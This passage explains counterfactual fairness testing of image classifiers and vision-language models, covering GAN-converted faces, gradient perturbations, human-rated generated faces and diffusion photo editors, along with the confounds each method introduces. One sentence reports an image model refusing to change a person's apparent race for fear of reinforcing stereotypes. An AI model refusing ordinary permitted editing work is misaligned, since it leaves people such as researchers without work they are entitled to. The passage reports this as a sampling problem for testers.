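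### DeepFAIT and CycleGAN

DeepFAIT converts faces with CycleGAN, an existing method that learns from two collections of pictures, one for each group. The collections don't have to contain matching pairs. CycleGAN trains a generator for each direction, T from A to B and T′ from B to A. It also trains a discriminator for each group, which estimates the probability that a picture is a real photo from that group. Three kinds of loss guide the training:

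- **Look like the target group.** With D as the discriminator for group B, this loss is the average of log D(b) over real photos b plus the average of log(1 − D(T(a))) over converted photos. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise it and the generator to lower it, which the generator does by producing pictures that pass as real photos from group B.
- **Stay close to the original.** This loss is the average size of T(a) − a, the difference between the converted picture and the original.
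- **Return to the original.** This loss is the average size of T′(T(a)) − a, the difference that remains after converting a picture to group B and back again. (The published formula leaves out "− a", which must be a misprint, because the text says the aim is to recover the original.)

The last two losses also apply in the other direction. DeepFAIT multiplies the closeness loss by 5 and the return loss by 10 in the total.

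The first loss alone would allow the generator to turn every man into the same convincing woman. The return loss prevents this, because it is impossible to recover different men from the same picture. The closeness loss discourages needless changes, such as a new background.

None of these losses includes a term for age. The first rewards anything that makes a picture more typical of the target collection, and collections differ in more than the protected attribute. DeepFAIT learned to convert gender by training on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan note in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) that young people make up a larger share of the women in CelebA than of the men. A generator that makes a man look younger as well as female may therefore score better with the discriminator than one that changes only his gender.

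After the conversion, DeepFAIT runs the model on both pictures and compares the labels. It can also look for more pairs with different labels by adding the same small perturbation to both pictures, much as ADF does with rows. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that names celebrities and another that sorts faces into nine age bands. To get a range of fairness levels, they made 40 altered copies of the celebrity network. Converting the gender changed the predicted name for 11% to 36% of the photos, depending on the copy.

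It is hard to call these flips discrimination, because the network's task is to recognize a particular person, and a photo of an actor converted into a woman arguably no longer shows him. A different name may therefore be a reasonable answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that the conversion may change the lighting and the features that identify a person. The age network's label should stay the same after a change of gender, but only if the person still looks the same age.

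### Fooling a gender classifier

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, found a way to avoid training a face generator. They tested detectors that decide whether a picture contains a face at all, which is a task where gender clearly shouldn't matter. They attached a gender classifier to the detector's early layers and changed each photo by

Δ = ε × sign(gradient of the gender classifier's loss).

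This raises or lowers each of the picture's pixel values by a small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the classifier's current answer less likely. If the answer changes from "male" to "female", the method treats the new picture as the man's female counterpart. NeuronFair then searches for a further perturbation that, when applied to both pictures, leaves the detector finding a face in only one of them.

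A simplified classifier shows why the counterpart needn't look female. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 12,288 numbers, which run from 0 to 1, and the average size of a weight is 0.02. Changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by

12,288 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 2.46.

If the score is the log-odds of "male", this takes the classifier from 90% confidence in "male" to 56% confidence in "female". Each number has moved by less than three levels on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A person would see the same man, perhaps with faint noise. The changes add up in the classifier because each one pushes the score in the same direction, but they don't reshape a jaw or lengthen hair.

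On one set of faces from CelebA, NeuronFair found 10,578 discriminatory instances for gender and 51,529 for race. These instances show that small, targeted changes can make the detector miss a face. They are much weaker evidence that it misses women or men more often, particularly because the gender classifier shares the detector's early layers. A perturbation aimed at the classifier can therefore easily disturb the detector too. A useful baseline would be a perturbation of the same size aimed at something irrelevant, such as whether the photo was taken indoors.

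Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that changing one attribute this way may also change another. They expect this to do little harm, because such perturbations don't reliably transfer from one classifier to another. But that also casts doubt on the method, because if a second gender classifier still predicts the original gender, the gender in the picture probably hasn't changed.

### A false finding from a faulty edit

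A real generator changes what people see, but it can change more than the protected feature. Suppose a shop uses a classifier to approve alcohol sales to customers who look at least 25. The classifier responds to apparent age and ignores sex. A tester uses the generator to turn 1,000 photos of men into photos of women. In 800 pairs only the sex changes, but in the other 200 the woman also looks five years younger.

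Of those 200 men, 60 looked between 25 and 29. The classifier approves them as men and refuses them as women. The tester finds a flip rate of 6%, with every flip against women. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2 ÷ 2⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, although the classifier has no sex bias.

More photos would only make the false result look more certain, because the test rules out chance and this error isn't due to chance. Running the classifier again would give the same answers. A baseline edit, in which the generator redraws each man as a man, might not help either, because the apparent ages might stay the same and the flips would then seem to come from sex alone.

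Human checks would help, but they have to be accurate. Suppose raters compare the apparent ages and catch 160 of the 200 faulty pairs, and these 160 are representative of the 200. After the tester removes them, 840 pairs remain, with 12 flips, all against women. The flip rate has fallen to 1.4%, but the p-value is still 0.0005.

As a further check, the tester could make the 200 men look five years younger while keeping them male. If the classifier then refuses 60 of them, age explains all the flips. The same kind of error can also hide a real bias. If the classifier favoured women, making some of them look younger would cancel part of their advantage.

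### Asking people what the pictures show

Ordinary photos have a similar problem, which is one reason researchers turned to generated faces. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) revisited a 2017 test of three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. The classifiers had made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so skin colour and hair length varied together.

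The researchers trained two classifiers of their own and found the same pattern on similar portraits. They then generated faces in which they could vary one feature at a time. Their generator turns a list of random numbers into a face. People rated a large sample of these faces for skin tone, hair length and other features, and the researchers used a linear model to find which direction to shift the numbers to change each feature. On the generated faces, the classifiers' errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but the experiment did not show the skin-tone bias that the portraits had suggested.

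Moving in the hair direction could still change other attributes, so people rated the finished pictures. The analysis used their ratings instead of the attributes the generator was supposed to produce. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not use a classifier for the ratings because any bias in it would have affected the test.

Liang and colleagues applied similar methods to face recognition. They made 100 sets of six faces, one for each combination of three races and two sexes. They varied each face's pose, lighting, age and expression, and painted the background white. Nine people rated each of the 10,200 pictures for skin type, gender, age, expression and how fake it looked, but not for pose or lighting, which the researchers could control more precisely. Nine people also judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person.

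The identity judgments always compared faces of the same race and sex. They can show that a man is still recognizably himself when he smiles. But there is no fact about whether a White man and a Black woman from one set are the same person, so raters couldn't have confirmed the match across race and sex.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used a larger version of this set to test CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person". Changing the smile altered the fit more than changing the age did, and lighting had about as much effect as age. A generator that adds a slight smile whenever it turns a man into a woman could therefore produce a gender gap by itself. The study also found small differences in brightness, which nobody had rated, between the groups' pictures.

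### Diffusion models and photo editors

Newer tests mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits a caption. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) changes only the words for race, gender or physical characteristics in a caption, and keeps the rest of the scene similar by controlling how the model connects words to parts of the picture. The researchers generated more pictures than they needed and filtered out the worse ones. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) used the resulting 171,000 captioned pictures to test models that write text about images.

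Many image-editing models now accept a real photo with an instruction such as "make this person an Asian woman". This removes the need for 21 converters, but the edits can still include unwanted changes. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), a model given only a text instruction relies on correlations in its training data, so even a minor edit can unintentionally change other things in the image.

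*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in three editors. The researchers took 84 portraits and asked for 20 changes unrelated to race, such as depicting the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. Two AI models judged that 62% to 71% of the results, depending on the editor, had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people.

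Thirty human raters saw the same racial pattern in a sample of the pictures, but much less lightening overall. On a scale where 3 means no change, they gave the three editors average scores of 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI judges gave 3.46 to 3.64. The direction of the finding therefore seems more reliable than its size. The uneven pattern matters most to a tester, because an edit that is supposed to change only gender could also lighten Black faces more than White ones, and that difference would look like an interaction of race and gender.

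Describing the person's visible features in the instruction reduced this problem in the editor with the largest racial changes. On a five-point scale, the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people. Editors can also refuse the task. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) gives examples of an image model refusing to change a person's apparent race because the result might reinforce stereotypes. If refusals are more common for some groups or photos, the remaining pairs are no longer a fair sample.

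### A test with edited photographs

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit side effects by editing only the face. They started with 48 photos of people in six occupations and had a Google image model make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. They compared these versions only with each other, not with the original photos, so any flaw common to every edit should largely cancel out.

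The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they had to choose which of two people earned more, they tended to pick men and often ranked Black women last. When they had to choose whom they would rather ask for directions, they tended to pick women. But they had been prompted to approximate how society might judge people, even if that judgment reflected stereotypes. Their answers may therefore reflect stereotypes the models have learned but would not necessarily act on.

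In another task, closer to a real decision, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on an occupation, a biography and a photo. Across all six occupations combined, only Llama 3.2 showed a statistically significant race effect. The p-value for race was 0.055 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for Gemini. None of the three models showed a significant gender effect. Opposite effects in different occupations could still have cancelled out.

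Chen and colleagues checked the pictures more thoroughly than many earlier studies did, but they used software instead of people. The average change per pixel was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, which suggests that the background and pose mostly stayed the same. GPT-4o recognized the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. Software also found that the expression differed from the usual one for that photo in 12.1% of versions, but removing those versions hardly changed the answers about asking for directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that apparent age may also have changed.

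| Study | Who checked the pictures | What they checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | nine people per judgment | skin type, gender, age, expression, fakeness, and identity within a group |
| Seo and colleagues | two AI models, with 30 people for a sample | success of the edit, skin tone, race, gender, age |
| Chen and colleagues | software and AI models | location of the changes, race, gender, expression |

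The most worrying result is that the direction of the race and gender gaps sometimes changed when Chen and colleagues repeated part of the test with an OpenAI image editor. They compared each gap under the two editors for three models and two questions, making 12 comparisons. The direction agreed only half the time in five of them, no better than chance, and every time in four. This check used only two photos per occupation, and small gaps can easily change direction. Still, a finding about the direction of a model's bias is hard to trust if it depends on the image editor. It seems sensible to run every image test with at least two editors.

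Editing only the face also creates mismatches. A man's face edited to look female is still on a man's body in men's clothes, much as flipping only the gender feature creates a female husband. In one of the salary tests, the gender gap was about a third larger when the edited face and original body differed in gender than when they matched.

### Which changes belong to the attribute

Even with a perfect image editor, someone has to specify what else should change along with the protected feature. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit that made women look male removed their makeup but kept their long hair, because the training photos included men with long hair, while makeup was more closely tied to being female. Those patterns in the photos don't determine whether a test of a hiring model should treat makeup as part of someone's sex.

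Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that labelled photos alone can't determine how a particular photo should change when one feature is edited. As with causal adjustment in tables, different causal models can fit the same data but imply different changes. Suppose the older people in a collection are mostly men and the younger people mostly women. An editor trained on these photos may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. It may also fail to turn her hair grey, although age does affect hair colour.

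Pan and Bareinboim also prove that knowing which features influence which isn't enough to determine the new picture. They therefore settle for a method that keeps changes consistent with the causal graph only for the features the user names as important. For a fairness test, that means listing in advance what the edit must preserve, what it may change, and why.

### Stated and spread-out attributes

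An input needs a generated counterpart when the protected attribute is spread across many parts of it instead of appearing in one place. Images are an extreme case, but some also show the attribute in a single place. For example, a photo of an identity card may have a sex field marked "F", and a tester can replace that letter without redrawing the face. The face itself has no single part that a tester could replace to change the attribute.

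A protected feature can be spread throughout a text, as it is in a face. Suppose a scholarship applicant never mentions her sex but writes about a girls' school, a pregnancy and her years in a women's football team. Replacing a few pronouns would leave these details unchanged, and replacing the details would create a different applicant. Dialect is also spread across a text. A language model can rewrite the essay, as a face generator does with a photo, but it may make the writing more confident while it changes the sex.

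A table with dependent features is a milder case. The sex column records the attribute directly, but relationship, occupation and height also contain information about it. TabChange handles these features much as CycleGAN handles faces, by training its encoder and decoder against a network that recognizes the group. Unlike with an image, a tester can read the 13 columns and see exactly which ones changed.

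Many inputs contain both explicit and indirect signals of a protected attribute, such as an application with a box for sex and a personal essay. To measure how much the essay reveals, the tester can delete every explicit mention of the attribute and train a classifier to predict it from the remaining text. If the classifier predicts it accurately, changing only the explicit mentions in a woman's application will produce one that is marked "male" but still reads as if a woman wrote it.
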